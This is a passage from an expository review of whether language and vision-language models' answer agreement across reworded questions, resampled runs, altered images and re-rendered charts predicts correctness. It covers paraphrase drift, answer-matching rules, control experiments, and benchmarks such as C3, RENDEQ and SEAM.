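If 2 per cent of rewordings are faulty, independently of one another, about 15 per cent of sets of eight contain at least one faulty rewording (1 − 0.98⁸). If 8 per cent are faulty, the share is 49 per cent (1 − 0.92⁸). The human check on GSM8K implies a fault rate of 7.6 per cent, which also gives 49 per cent with 8.44 rewordings per question. For the stricter version, a fault rate of 2.3 per cent means that 16 per cent of sets contain at least one faulty rewording with GPT-5 as second judge, and 10 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini.

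These figures are rough upper estimates. Annotators may have rejected some sound rewordings, although they may also have missed some faulty ones. Faults probably also cluster, because some questions are hard to reword in all eight attempts, and clustering leaves more sets without faults. Most importantly, a change of meaning need not change the answer. If 49 per cent of the GSM8K sets contained a rewording with a different correct answer, a model that answered every rewording correctly would get mixed grades on about half of the sets. GPT-4.1 got mixed grades on only 15 per cent, and GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and the largest Qwen 3 model did so on about 16 per cent. The same faulty rewordings may have lowered every strong model's grades, or some sound wordings may be hard for all of them.

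Other measurements of drift give rates of similar size. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare paraphrased reasoning with the original, on 100 examples from each subject. GPT-5.1 judged 98 per cent of the paraphrases equivalent in science, 93 per cent in mathematics and 92 per cent in logic. Passages of reasoning are usually longer than questions, so paraphrasing them offers more places for an error.

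Human writers also change the meaning. For each of 1,000 reasoning problems, Srikanth and colleagues had three paid workers write three rewordings each, which would make 9,000. They checked every rewording by hand and kept 7,782, so about 14 per cent seem to have failed. Their standard was looser than exact equivalence, since a rewording could add small details if the correct answer stayed the same. Four people judged a sample of 100 rewordings, and their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

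Stricter filtering can also exclude rewrites that leave the answer unchanged. Srikanth and colleagues considered using entailment models like the one in the pipeline above but found them too strict. In one of their examples, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" can replace "The man got a discount" without changing the answer to the problem, although the sentences aren't equivalent. They also found that machine-written rewordings were less varied than human ones, and that the model RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine-written ones in three of four datasets. A strict filter may therefore raise agreement partly by removing drift and partly by making the test easier. The fall in GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate could have both causes.

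### Hints, fragments and copies

A rewording can leave the correct answer unchanged and still spoil the comparison. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) audited 400 rewordings written by a small Qwen model, two for each of 200 questions. Six stopped mid-sentence, all of them from GSM8K, the dataset with the longest questions.

Some rewordings included a step the model was supposed to work out. In one problem, a person had five pen pals and stopped writing to two, and the rewording mentioned "the remaining 3". A model that misses the subtraction may fail on the original and succeed on the rewording. Its answers would then differ because the rewording is easier. If every rewording contains the hint, the answers may all agree and be correct even though the model can't solve the original problem.

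In 13 rewordings, the numbers differed from those in the original. All 13 expressed equivalent quantities, such as "10 years" for "a decade", so Singh and colleagues describe semantic drift as rare. But comparing numbers can't detect a change from "more than" to "fewer than". *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a program to make the same comparison and request a new paraphrase until the numbers match. This rule would reject the harmless "10 years" and still miss a switch to "fewer than".

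Repetition was far more common than any of these faults. For 138 of the 200 questions, the two rewordings were identical, so the second added no evidence. Eight GSM8K questions had byte-for-byte identical rewordings, which guaranteed matching answers because random sampling was off. All eight received the maximum consistency score of 1, while the averages for the other GSM8K questions ranged from 0.79 to 0.85. Faghih and colleagues' word-overlap filter would remove copies of the original, but it doesn't compare the rewordings with one another.

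Altered images have a similar problem, though the usual fault is lost information. Cropping a chart may remove the bar for March, and blurring it may make a 3 look like an 8. Whether an alteration is harmless depends on the question, so no single strength of blur or crop is safe for a whole collection. Trimming the edge of a street photograph may not affect "Is there a bus?" but can change the answer to "How many people are there?" Mirroring it can reverse the answers to questions about left and right. One check is to show the altered image to people who haven't seen the original and discard it if they can't answer the question. Redrawing a chart from its data avoids the problem, because the program that draws it controls what changes.

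### When do two answers match?

A rule for matching answers that is too strict creates disagreement that isn't there, and one that is too loose hides real disagreement.

Exact matching counts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as three different answers. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which measures how rewording changes benchmark scores, uses a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as a judge, and it accepts all three. Faghih and colleagues convert equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, to one form before comparing them.

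The scoring rule can matter more than the wording of the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. One standard way of scoring multiple-choice questions ignores the text the model writes and takes the option to which it assigns the highest probability. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model compared the written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation was 0.005. On mathematics problems, a program that simplified the expressions before comparing them gave similarly stable results without a model as judge.

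Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring, but their own human check suggests that some of it is real. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six collections, under all 12 versions of the instructions. On 27 per cent of the questions, the model was right under some versions and wrong under others. Its accuracy can still stay almost constant, because when the version changes, the model gets some questions wrong that it had right and a similar number right that it had wrong.

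The judge in that experiment had the correct answer to compare with. A label-free method has to compare the model's answers with one another, which is harder when near matches count. Suppose two readings of a chart match if they differ by no more than 2. Then 38 matches 40, and 40 matches 42, but 38 doesn't match 42, so the readings don't fall into clear groups and the most common answer depends on where the grouping starts. In set C (40, 38, 45, 40, 35, 42, 40 and 50), this tolerance raises the number of matching pairs from 3 to 9 out of 28.

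Some studies compare grades instead of answers, which measures something different. Set C has three right answers and five wrong ones, so its most common grade is "wrong" (5/8), even though its most common answer, 40, is right. A model that gave eight different wrong answers would have perfectly consistent grades. Faghih and colleagues therefore calculate some of their mathematics results twice, once grouping all wrong answers together and once counting each wrong value separately.

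A measure of agreement also needs a rule for refusals, because if they count as answers, a model that refuses everything has perfect agreement. In one test by Faghih and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B didn't attempt 95 per cent of the SimpleQA questions. Its mismatch rate was only 2.6 per cent, but its accuracy was 0.9 per cent.

### Controls for an uncertain rewrite

Repeating the original question shows how much the answers vary without any rewording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) ran one prompt with ten random seeds, then ran 30 variants of the prompt with random sampling off, and compared the standard deviations of the responses. If a model gave fewer than two valid responses to the repeated prompt, the study recorded the variation as undefined instead of zero, so that refusals wouldn't be counted as stability.

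Without repeated runs, random variation can look like an effect of wording. Two of the models that Srikanth and colleagues imagine are both right on 80 per cent of rewordings. One gets either all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, while the other gets four in five versions of every question right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models, but it lies entirely between questions for the first and entirely between wordings for the second. Random sampling could produce the second pattern even if the wording had no effect. *Brittlebench* (2026) gives a formula that splits the variance into parts for the difficulty of the question, the wording and the run. If the variation between runs isn't separated out, it is included in the wording's share, which is then only an upper bound on the effect of wording.

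Another control is an identity rewrite, which puts the unchanged question through every step a rewording would go through, including the comparison of answers. Any disagreement must then come from the model's randomness or the measuring process. Cho and colleagues' catalogue of rules includes one that leaves the input unchanged and others that should change the answer, such as adding a negation. Giving the equivalence judge questions altered by these other rules would show how many real changes in meaning it misses.

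*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of any prompt change with that of a harmless baseline, such as adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence at the start. If adding the sentence changes as many answers as rewording does, the model may be reacting to any change in the text. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) use adding a neutral sentence as their main method, partly because paraphrasing can change the meaning.

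People can check a random sample of the rewordings, but a small sample can miss changes in meaning. If 100 sampled rewordings contain no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, up to 22 per cent of sets of eight would contain a faulty rewording. It also helps to check more than meaning. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether each paraphrase follows the rewriting instruction, stays close in meaning and resembles something a real user might write.

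Using different models to write, judge and answer the questions reduces the risk that one model's misreading passes through every stage. The choice of models can also change the results. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) found that paraphrases and synonyms changed answers more often than new formatting, reordered sentences or irrelevant additions did in 64 of 68 combinations of model, task and method. When a model from another company reviewed 1,486 of the original judge's decisions, the two agreed with a kappa of only 0.50, and this difference had the same direction in only 20 of 36 combinations. The results also varied with the model that wrote the rewordings. Across eight combinations, effect sizes correlated at 0.79 between two Qwen models, but at only 0.34 between the smaller Qwen model and one from Xiaomi.

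The most direct control is to calculate the coupling twice, with and without the suspect rewordings. The choice of which rewordings to remove must not depend on the tested model's answers, because removing those that produced odd answers automatically raises agreement. *The Wording Effect* checks every rewording before any tested model receives it. Removing rewordings also lowers K, which raises average agreement even if none of the removed ones were faulty. A fair comparison therefore removes the same number of rewordings at random from each set and recalculates the AUROC. If removing the suspect rewordings changes the AUROC more than removing random ones does, the suspect ones probably made the original coupling look stronger or weaker than it was.

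## Does agreement track correct answers when questions are reworded or images lightly altered?

The claim that a model is right more often on questions where its answers agree is easily confused with the claim that models with higher agreement score higher. A system that decides when to abstain relies on the first claim. The second matters to someone choosing a model, and it can hold when the first fails. Suppose one model gives the same answer to every rewording of every question and is right on 90 per cent of questions. Another gives its most common answer to five of every eight rewordings, whatever the question, and is right on 50 per cent. The more consistent model is more accurate, but neither model's agreement varies between questions, so agreement can't show which of either model's answers to trust.

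### A neutral sentence before the question

Wu and colleagues tested the first claim on 16 models, the newest from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They added a short sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, one problem asks how many more people visited Buckingham Palace on one day than on the day before, and the added sentence was "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to the versions with added sentences, with random sampling on.

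Their score, which they call cross-contextual consistency or C3, measures how far the added sentences shift the model's answers. When answers either match or don't, it depends on three match rates. Let a be the share of matching pairs among the answers to the original question, b the share among the answers to the altered versions, and m the share when each pair takes one answer from each group. Then

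C3 = 1 − ½(a + b − 2m).

If the model always answers 40 in both conditions, all three rates are 1 and so is C3. If it always answers 40 to the original and 45 to the altered versions, a and b are 1, m is 0, and C3 is 0. But if it guesses evenly among four answers in both conditions, all three rates are 0.25 and C3 is still 1. The score therefore measures sensitivity to the added sentence, and a model that guesses counts as consistent if the sentence doesn't change how it guesses.

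Wu and colleagues compared C3 with pairwise agreement among resampled answers, pairwise agreement among answers to reworded questions, and the confidence from 0 to 100 that the model reports when asked. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the 16 models.

| Benchmark | Resampling | Rewording | Reported confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
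| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (Python programs) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |

Agreement predicted correctness well on arithmetic and biographies but poorly on the statistics questions, where resampling ranked a right answer below a wrong one in about 42 per cent of comparisons. The models' reported confidence predicted correctness at close to chance level on every task, because they often reported nearly 100 per cent confidence in wrong answers.

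Agreement scores can rank correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well and still be poor estimates of the probability that an answer is correct. On SimpleQA, resampling had an AUROC of 0.792 but an expected calibration error of 0.393, so its agreement scores were far from the actual rates of correct answers. C3 reduced the calibration error to 0.166. Users therefore can't infer much about accuracy from a threshold such as "answer if agreement exceeds 0.8" until they have tested it on questions with known answers.

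### What counts as a right answer affects the result

These AUROC values depend on an unusual definition of success. Wu and colleagues count a question as answered correctly if at least half of the model's sampled answers are right. Set C, with three right answers out of eight, would count as a failure even though its most common answer is right.

This definition strengthens the link with agreement by construction. If no answer reaches half of the total, the right answer can't either, so every question with badly scattered answers counts as a failure. In the six-question example from the first section, counting question 3 as wrong because only 3/8 of its answers were right raises the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.81 without changing any of the model's answers. The figures in the table may therefore overstate how well agreement would identify correct majority votes. The comparison between C3 and the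 other methods is less affected. If anything, the definition should favour resampling and rewording, because C3 doesn't penalize steady guessing.

### Rewording did no better than asking again

In all six rows of the table, agreement across rewordings has a lower AUROC than agreement across repeated runs of the same question. This is surprising, since rewording can expose errors that repetition misses, as with the prime number 3691. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the model that writes the rewordings, which may accidentally change the meaning. They also note that a model can give the same wrong answer under every wording.

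Half of this evidence is doubtful. On SVAMP, the AUROC for rewording is exactly 0.020 lower than for resampling for all 16 models. On HumanEval and SimpleQA, each model's rewording results differ from its resampling results by nearly the same amount on every measure. Separate experiments wouldn't produce such a pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it.

Resampling still did better on average on the other three benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the gap was only 0.009. Rewording did better for five of the 16 models on CommonsenseQA and for two on the statistics questions. The safest conclusion is that rewording gave no visible advantage over resampling, at least with rewordings that nobody had checked as strictly as those of Faghih and colleagues.

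Wu and colleagues compared the number of correct answers with and without the added sentences, to check whether the sentences gave hints or distracted the models. On the statistics questions, the differences centred on zero across 26 models, so the sentences did not make the questions easier or harder overall. A few sentences could still have helped or misled the models.

The wording of the sentences mattered little. On SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.823 with sentences from GPT-4.1, 0.833 with sentences from the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and 0.801 with random snippets of web text. Wu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.813 when they replaced C3 with m alone, the plain match rate between the two groups of answers. Adding the sentences therefore gained about 0.02 over resampling, which had an AUROC of 0.792.

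### Averages hide large differences between models

On the statistics questions, the AUROC for resampling ranged from 0.477 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 0.784 for the one with 405 billion. GPT-4.1 reached 0.739, but GPT-4.1-mini reached only 0.536. A user who measured how well agreement predicts correctness on GPT-4.1 and then switched to the cheaper model would lose most of that predictive value.

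C3's advantage also varies. For GPT-4.1, it beat resampling on SVAMP, CommonsenseQA and the statistics questions, but lost on FActScore, HumanEval and SimpleQA.

Wu and colleagues conclude that C3 becomes more informative as models grow. Their results for the Llama family support this on four of the six benchmarks. On the other two, C3's AUROC was lower for the largest Llama than for the smallest, falling from 0.942 to 0.674 on SimpleQA and from 0.851 to 0.806 on HumanEval. The smallest model's SimpleQA score probably rests on very few right answers, so it may be unreliable. Even so, we can't assume that C3 becomes more informative with size on every kind of question.

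### Consistent and wrong

To find the questions where consistency doesn't track accuracy, Wu and colleagues averaged accuracy and C3 over the 16 models for each question and split the questions at the median of each measure. They call questions with high accuracy and high consistency "mastered", and those with high accuracy but low consistency "brittle". Low accuracy with low consistency suggests that the models never learned the material. Questions with low accuracy but high consistency are "biased", meaning that the models tend to answer wrongly and keep the same answer when sentences are added. The statistics questions include a large cluster of biased ones, which fits the low AUROC for statistics.

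The number of "biased" questions doesn't measure the rate of unanimous errors, because splitting the questions at the medians partly fixes the size of each group. If 50 of 100 questions have high accuracy, 50 have high consistency and 35 have both, then 15 must be "brittle" and 15 "biased". Apart from ties, these two groups are always the same size over the whole collection, however rare unanimous errors are. Averaging over models also hides whether they give the same wrong answer or different ones. Comparing benchmarks is more useful, because the share of questions in each group can differ widely between them.

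### Steady accuracy, unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues gave the filtered rewordings described in the previous section to 13 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and six sizes of Qwen 3. Average accuracy on the rewordings was within 7.3 percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, and often within two. But in up to 47.6 per cent of equivalence sets, a model's answers received conflicting grades, such as right for one wording and wrong for another.

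The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 was right on 16.9 per cent of 385 TruthfulQA questions, both in the original wording and by majority grade across all wordings. The reported rates imply that it lost about 22 questions it had originally answered correctly and gained about 22 others, so the changes cancelled out. About 45 more questions moved between wrong answers and refusals, which didn't affect accuracy.

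The paper also reports how often each model was right on at least one wording, how often it was right on all of them, and how often grades conflicted when its original answer was right and when it was not. The table gives these percentages for TruthfulQA.

| Model | Right on original | Right on at least one | Right on all | Conflict if original right | Conflict if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 22.7 | 54.2 |
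| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 28.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 31.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 81.8 | 87.6 | 69.8 | 14.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 69.0 | 29.8 | 44.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 51.0 | 13.1 | 55.3 | 48.6 |

The last two columns bear most directly on coupling. For GPT-4.1, conflicts were more than twice as common when the original answer wasn't right. About 70 per cent of its sets had uniform grades, and about 84 per cent of those sets were right throughout, compared with 76 per cent of its original answers. For the four least accurate of the 13 models, including Llama 3 8B, conflicts were more common when the original answer was right. When a model rarely knows the answer, more of its right answers may be lucky guesses, which rewording can easily change.

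These conflict rates need some caution because they are inconsistent with another table in the same paper. That table reports conflicting grades for GPT-4.1 on only 21 per cent of TruthfulQA sets, but the figures above imply that 85.7 − 58.5 = 27.2 per cent of its sets contained both right and other answers. The contrast between the last two columns is safer evidence than any single rate.

On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, all 13 models had fewer conflicts when the original answer was right. The pattern seems to reverse on SimpleQA, where ten of the 12 models that answered any original question correctly had more conflicts when they were right. GPT-4.1-mini's conflict rate was 44.2 per cent when it was right and 22.6 per cent otherwise.

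This reversal is probably due more to the grading than to the models, since different wrong answers to a factual question receive the same grade. Wu and colleagues compared the answers themselves on a verified version of SimpleQA, and for the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, agreement across resampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.850. The results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier experiment varied the wording and this one varied only the random draws. But a system without an answer key can only compare answers, and matching grades are a poor proxy for matching answers.

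### What being right once is worth

Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. They argue that a free-form answer is very unlikely to be right by luck, since even a question about a capital city has thousands of possible answers.

This is persuasive for obscure names, but less so when there are few plausible answers. More wordings also give a model more chances to be right. If it has an independent 10 per cent chance of being right on each of nine wordings, it will be right at least once 61 per cent of the time, but without an answer key nobody can tell which answer is right.

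They tried to recover this knowledge by having models reword a question before answering it. On a subset of SimpleQA, the share of right answers rose for six of seven models, from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent for GPT-4.1. But some of the weaker models also gave many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent right, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

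### Small changes to images

Slightly altering an image is less likely to change a question's meaning than rewording the question is. For example, moving a photograph a few pixels to the left leaves the answer to nearly every question about it the same. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested models with such shifts, slight geometric changes, rescaling with padding, and rewordings and translations of the question. Many answers changed under at least one of these, even with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, leading models in early 2025. A model's answer was much more likely to be correct if it stayed the same under every change.

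They also found that the stability of small open models could predict whether much larger closed models would be right. A small model's stability can show that a question is easy, for instance because the object in the picture is large and clear, but not what a different model has learned. Question difficulty may also explain part of the link between stability and correctness within one model, so that link could weaken on a set of questions of similar difficulty.

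*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) alters the image and the question together. It groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, which is zero when all answers fall into one group and highest when they spread evenly over many. High entropy is taken as a sign that the answer is probably made up. Across ten models and four benchmarks, the method detected wrong answers better than the methods it was compared with. Sets A and B would both have an entropy of zero, so entropy, like agreement, cannot distinguish them.

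### Do more consistent models score higher?

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the correlation between a model's accuracy on the original questions and its average agreement varied by benchmark. It was above 0.99 on GSM8K, 0.86 on TruthfulQA and −0.12 on SimpleQA. For TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, agreement refers to grades. The three most consistent models on SimpleQA mostly declined to answer, and were right on fewer than 1 per cent of the original questions.

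The near-perfect correlation on GSM8K is largely arithmetic, because agreement can't be lower than the share of right answers. GPT-4.1 was right on 89.7 per cent of rewordings on average, and its average agreement was 93.6 per cent. The smallest Qwen 3 was right on 58.3 per cent, with agreement of 66.7 per cent. High accuracy therefore guarantees high agreement, but a model can also have high agreement because it repeats the same wrong answers.

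In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They gave the rewordings to 34 models, the newest from late 2024. Scores fell significantly on the rewordings, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. A benchmark with one fixed wording can therefore show which of two models is better but still overstate how well both would do with ordinary users.

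The weakest models in the study show that a model can be consistent without being accurate. Falcon 7B, two sizes of BLOOM and a small EuroLLM model had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 per cent, which is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The most likely explanation is that each always chose the same option number. Lunardi and colleagues kept the options in the same order when they reworded the questions, so such a model would have perfect agreement without using the question at all, a pattern that shuffling the options would reveal.

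Wu and colleagues used C3 to measure the consistency of 26 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on the MMLU statistics questions, and newer models were generally more consistent. This comparison between models doesn't show whether GPT-5's remaining errors are less consistent than its right answers.

None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026. Current models usually reason at length before answering, so the closest evidence is the row for Qwen 3 32B with reasoning in the TruthfulQA table. Its conflict rate was 14.2 per cent when the original answer was right and 50.0 per cent when it was wrong, a wider gap than without reasoning. But the runs with and without reasoning covered somewhat different questions, and the 50.0 per cent figure is based on only about 50 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent. Better models make fewer errors, so more questions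 are needed to measure the link between conflicts and errors.

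## How does re-rendering a chart guarantee equivalent inputs and an exact answer key?

Redrawing a chart from known data avoids the changes in meaning that rewording a question can introduce. The data also determines the correct answer, however the chart is drawn. Khanbayov and Kurban built RENDEQ, which generates such charts, to measure how closely agreement is tied to correctness in vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

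### From a table of data to eight images

RENDEQ starts with a small table of invented data and a question about it. An answer program calculates the correct answer from the table and records every value it used. A renderer then draws the table K times, normally eight, in different styles. No model takes part until the images are finished, so a model's mistakes can't get into the answer key.

*RENDEQ*, the dataset's published description, includes one full example. The table has five categories: South (93.8), Site D (92.8), Q4 (82.5), Site C (8.2) and Q3 (5.3). The question is "Which category has the highest value?" The answer program compares the five values, returns South, and stores all five as the correct intermediate readings. The renderer then draws eight bar charts. One uses the Plotly plotting library and a colour-blind-friendly palette, and the others combine other settings. The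 tested model gets one image at a time, always with the same question.

Khanbayov and Kurban ran the generator three times with different random seeds. Each run produced 350 questions, 50 for each type of chart, which makes 8,400 images in total. The generator can vary the following:

| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| Chart family | bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line, scatter, pie, logarithmic axis |
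| Question type | reading a value, comparing values, finding the highest or lowest, direction of a trend, arithmetic |
| Style, any chart | plotting library, palette, theme, gridlines, aspect ratio, markers, font, ticks, legend, resolution |
| Style, some charts | direction, order and value labels of bars; stacking order; starting angle and pulled-out slices of a pie; line style; whether the axis starts at zero |
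| Difficulty | number of series and points, precision, near-ties, overlap |

Only the style changes within an equivalence set.

### What the exact key makes visible

If a model answers South for one image and Site D for another with random sampling off, the style must have caused the change, since nothing else differs. An experimenter can then change one style factor at a time to see which one matters.

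Suppose two drawings of the same chart differ in library, palette and font, and the model gives a different answer for each. If we turn the first drawing into the second by changing one factor at a time, the answer must change on at least one step. The disagreement between two random styles therefore can't exceed the sum of the disagreements caused by each factor. If changing the library alone changes 10 per cent of answers, the palette 2 per cent and the font 1 per cent, changing all three changes at most 13 per cent. Khanbayov and Kurban prove this for any number of factors, provided the renderer sets each one independently. They also prove that holding a factor fixed can't reduce disagreement by more than that factor's own contribution. A long list of style factors therefore doesn't guarantee a demanding test, because factors that rarely change an answer add little even in combination.

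The stored readings help locate errors. In separate queries, Khanbayov and Kurban ask the model for the values that the answer program used. If the model reads all five bars correctly and still answers Site D, they count it as a reasoning failure. If it misreads any bar, they count it as a perception failure, even when the final answer is right. A model that reads Site C as 12 instead of 8.2 and answers South therefore has a perception failure, although the misreading did not affect the answer.

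This lets perception failures accumulate. A model that reads each bar correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently, will read all five correctly only 59 per cent of the time. The value a model reports when asked for it in a separate query may also differ from the one it used to answer the question, and Khanbayov and Kurban say they did not validate these queries.

### The same data can be harder to read

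The guarantee covers the data behind the images, but not whether each image shows enough of it to answer the question. In the example, South and Site D differ by 1.0. On an axis from 0 to 100, that difference is 4 pixels if the axis is 400 pixels tall and 1 pixel if it is 100 pixels tall. Legible value labels make the comparison trivial. Sorting the bars by height also makes it easier, because the tallest bar is then at one end.

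A model that alternates between South and Site D on a small, unlabelled chart therefore doesn't necessarily read charts poorly. The key still counts Site D as wrong, so the minimum error rate calculated from disagreement still holds, but some of the errors come from the drawing. Such charts can also strengthen the coupling between disagreement and error, since illegible images produce answers that are both scattered and wrong. This stronger coupling is useful to a system that abstains, because the system should decline to answer about an unreadable chart, but it is misleading as a measure of how well the model handles harmless changes of style.

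If one point in a scatter chart covers another in all eight drawings, the model may miss the hidden point every time and give the same wrong answer. Changing the colours and fonts won't expose the error, because the overlap comes from the data.

Legibility also depends on the model, so a resolution that is harmless for one can hide information from another. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) rendered text as images at 50, 100 and 200 dots per inch and checked by eye that people could read all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3 per cent of the questions without error at 200 dots per inch but only 57.4 per cent at 50, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 96.9 to 93.5 per cent.

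To check legibility, Van Sprang and colleagues have each model transcribe the text and separately analyse the questions whose text it transcribes perfectly. For *ChartDiff*, a collection of 8,541 pairs of charts, Ye (2026) inspected the charts by hand for legends that cover data, missing points and inconsistent axes. The paper on RENDEQ describes no comparable inspection. Poor legibility can lead to wrong answers. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did well on clean charts, but their accuracy dropped significantly when parts of the chart were deliberately corrupted or covered, and they sometimes made up values.

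### A plotting library changes many things at once

RENDEQ draws charts with two libraries, Plotly and Matplotlib, and nearly every set of eight contains both. Switching libraries can change spacing, tick positions, label placement and letter shapes all at once. Khanbayov and Kurban concede that this is less purely cosmetic than changing the palette, which alters little besides the colours. The choice of library changed answers more than any other factor in their experiments, but the result doesn't show which visual feature was responsible. If one library tends to draw less legible charts, some of what looks like sensitivity to style is a loss of information.

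Ye found that the plotting library made relatively little difference to strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models are newer than the three Khanbayov and Kurban tested, which may explain why the results differ. But Ye scored written comparisons of two charts and did not redraw the same data in each library. A model's average score can also stay the same across libraries while many of its individual answers change, as happened with rewordings.

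### How close is close enough?

About 30 per cent of RENDEQ's questions have numerical answers, and Khanbayov and Kurban accept any answer within 5 per cent of the true value. If the question were "What is the value for South?", they would accept anything from 89.1 to 98.5. That range includes 92.8, the value for Site D, so a model that read the wrong bar would still be marked right.

The same tolerance is much stricter for short bars. On the 400-pixel axis, 5 per cent of South's value is about 19 pixels, while 5 per cent of Q3's is about one. On a logarithmic axis, the tolerance covers the same distance for every value. A difference in accuracy between chart families could therefore come partly from the scoring rule.

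The tolerance could also cause a misreading to be counted as faulty reasoning. Suppose it applies to the intermediate readings, and a model reads South as 93 and Site D as 94. Both readings would pass, so the model's wrong answer, Site D, would count as a reasoning failure even though it follows from those readings.

The answer key is exact, but the grade depends on the tolerance chosen. When Khanbayov and Kurban widened the tolerance from 1 to 10 per cent, the AUROC of agreement fell by 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the model.

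### The same words as text and as an image

Other test sets are also built from equivalent inputs. Van Sprang and colleagues give a model the same question as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They use three existing benchmarks, along with new systems of equations that the models can't have seen in training. Their consistency score is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in all three formats.

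Among questions whose text the model had transcribed perfectly, consistency ranged from 6.6 per cent for the smallest DeepSeek model to 90.7 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Including questions with transcription errors barely changed the scores, so misread text explains little of the inconsistency. Of the questions GPT-5-mini answered correctly in at least one format, it failed 8.7 per cent in another. Most models did better with text than with images. Telling them to transcribe the image first helped some and hurt others, so reading the words correctly didn't by itself make images as useful as text.

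It is hard to guess which visual changes will matter. Most models' accuracy varied by less than 2 percentage points between fonts, even though one was cursive, but most did better with coloured text than with black text.

The guarantee is strong because both formats contain the same characters, but the test is narrow. Van Sprang and colleagues left out long questions and questions with mathematical typesetting, and their main test used black text on a white background, which is cleaner than most photographs of documents.

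### One position in two notations

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses fields that already have both a written and a visual notation. A chess position can be a line of letters and numbers or a picture of the board, and a molecule can be a string of symbols or a structural diagram. The paper also uses music and networks of connected points. Existing software converts one notation into the other. There are 3,200 four-option questions.

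GPT-5 was right on 80.4 per cent of questions in written notation and 63.2 per cent in visual notation, and it gave the same answer to both on 62.7 per cent. To interpret that figure, suppose that two unrelated solvers are right with probabilities p and q and choose evenly among the three wrong options when they are wrong. They match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3.

With GPT-5's two accuracies, this gives 53 per cent, so the model's agreement was only about 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy alone would produce. Tang and colleagues use a similar baseline, with a single accuracy for both notations, and find that most of the 21 models they tested were much closer to that baseline than to perfect agreement.

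They treat this as a weakness, since a model that understood both notations would give the same answer in both. But nearly independent errors make agreement better evidence that an answer is correct. If GPT-5's errors in the two notations were fully independent, its matching answers would be right about 95 per cent of the time. Its answers match more often than independence would predict, and the totals don't show how many of the extra matches are shared errors.

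The notations aren't perfectly equivalent. The written form of a chess position records whether a player may still castle, which a picture of the board doesn't always show. Tang and colleagues say that these gaps affect very few questions. Legibility also matters, for text as well as images. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and the software that creates them often splits the string for a molecule into pieces that mean nothing in chemistry.

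When one model fails, another's success can show that the input contained the information needed. On the network questions, Claude 4.1 Opus answered 97.4 per cent correctly from the written form, so missing information can't explain GPT-5's 79.1 per cent. No model got above 70 per cent from the pictures alone, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the drawings.

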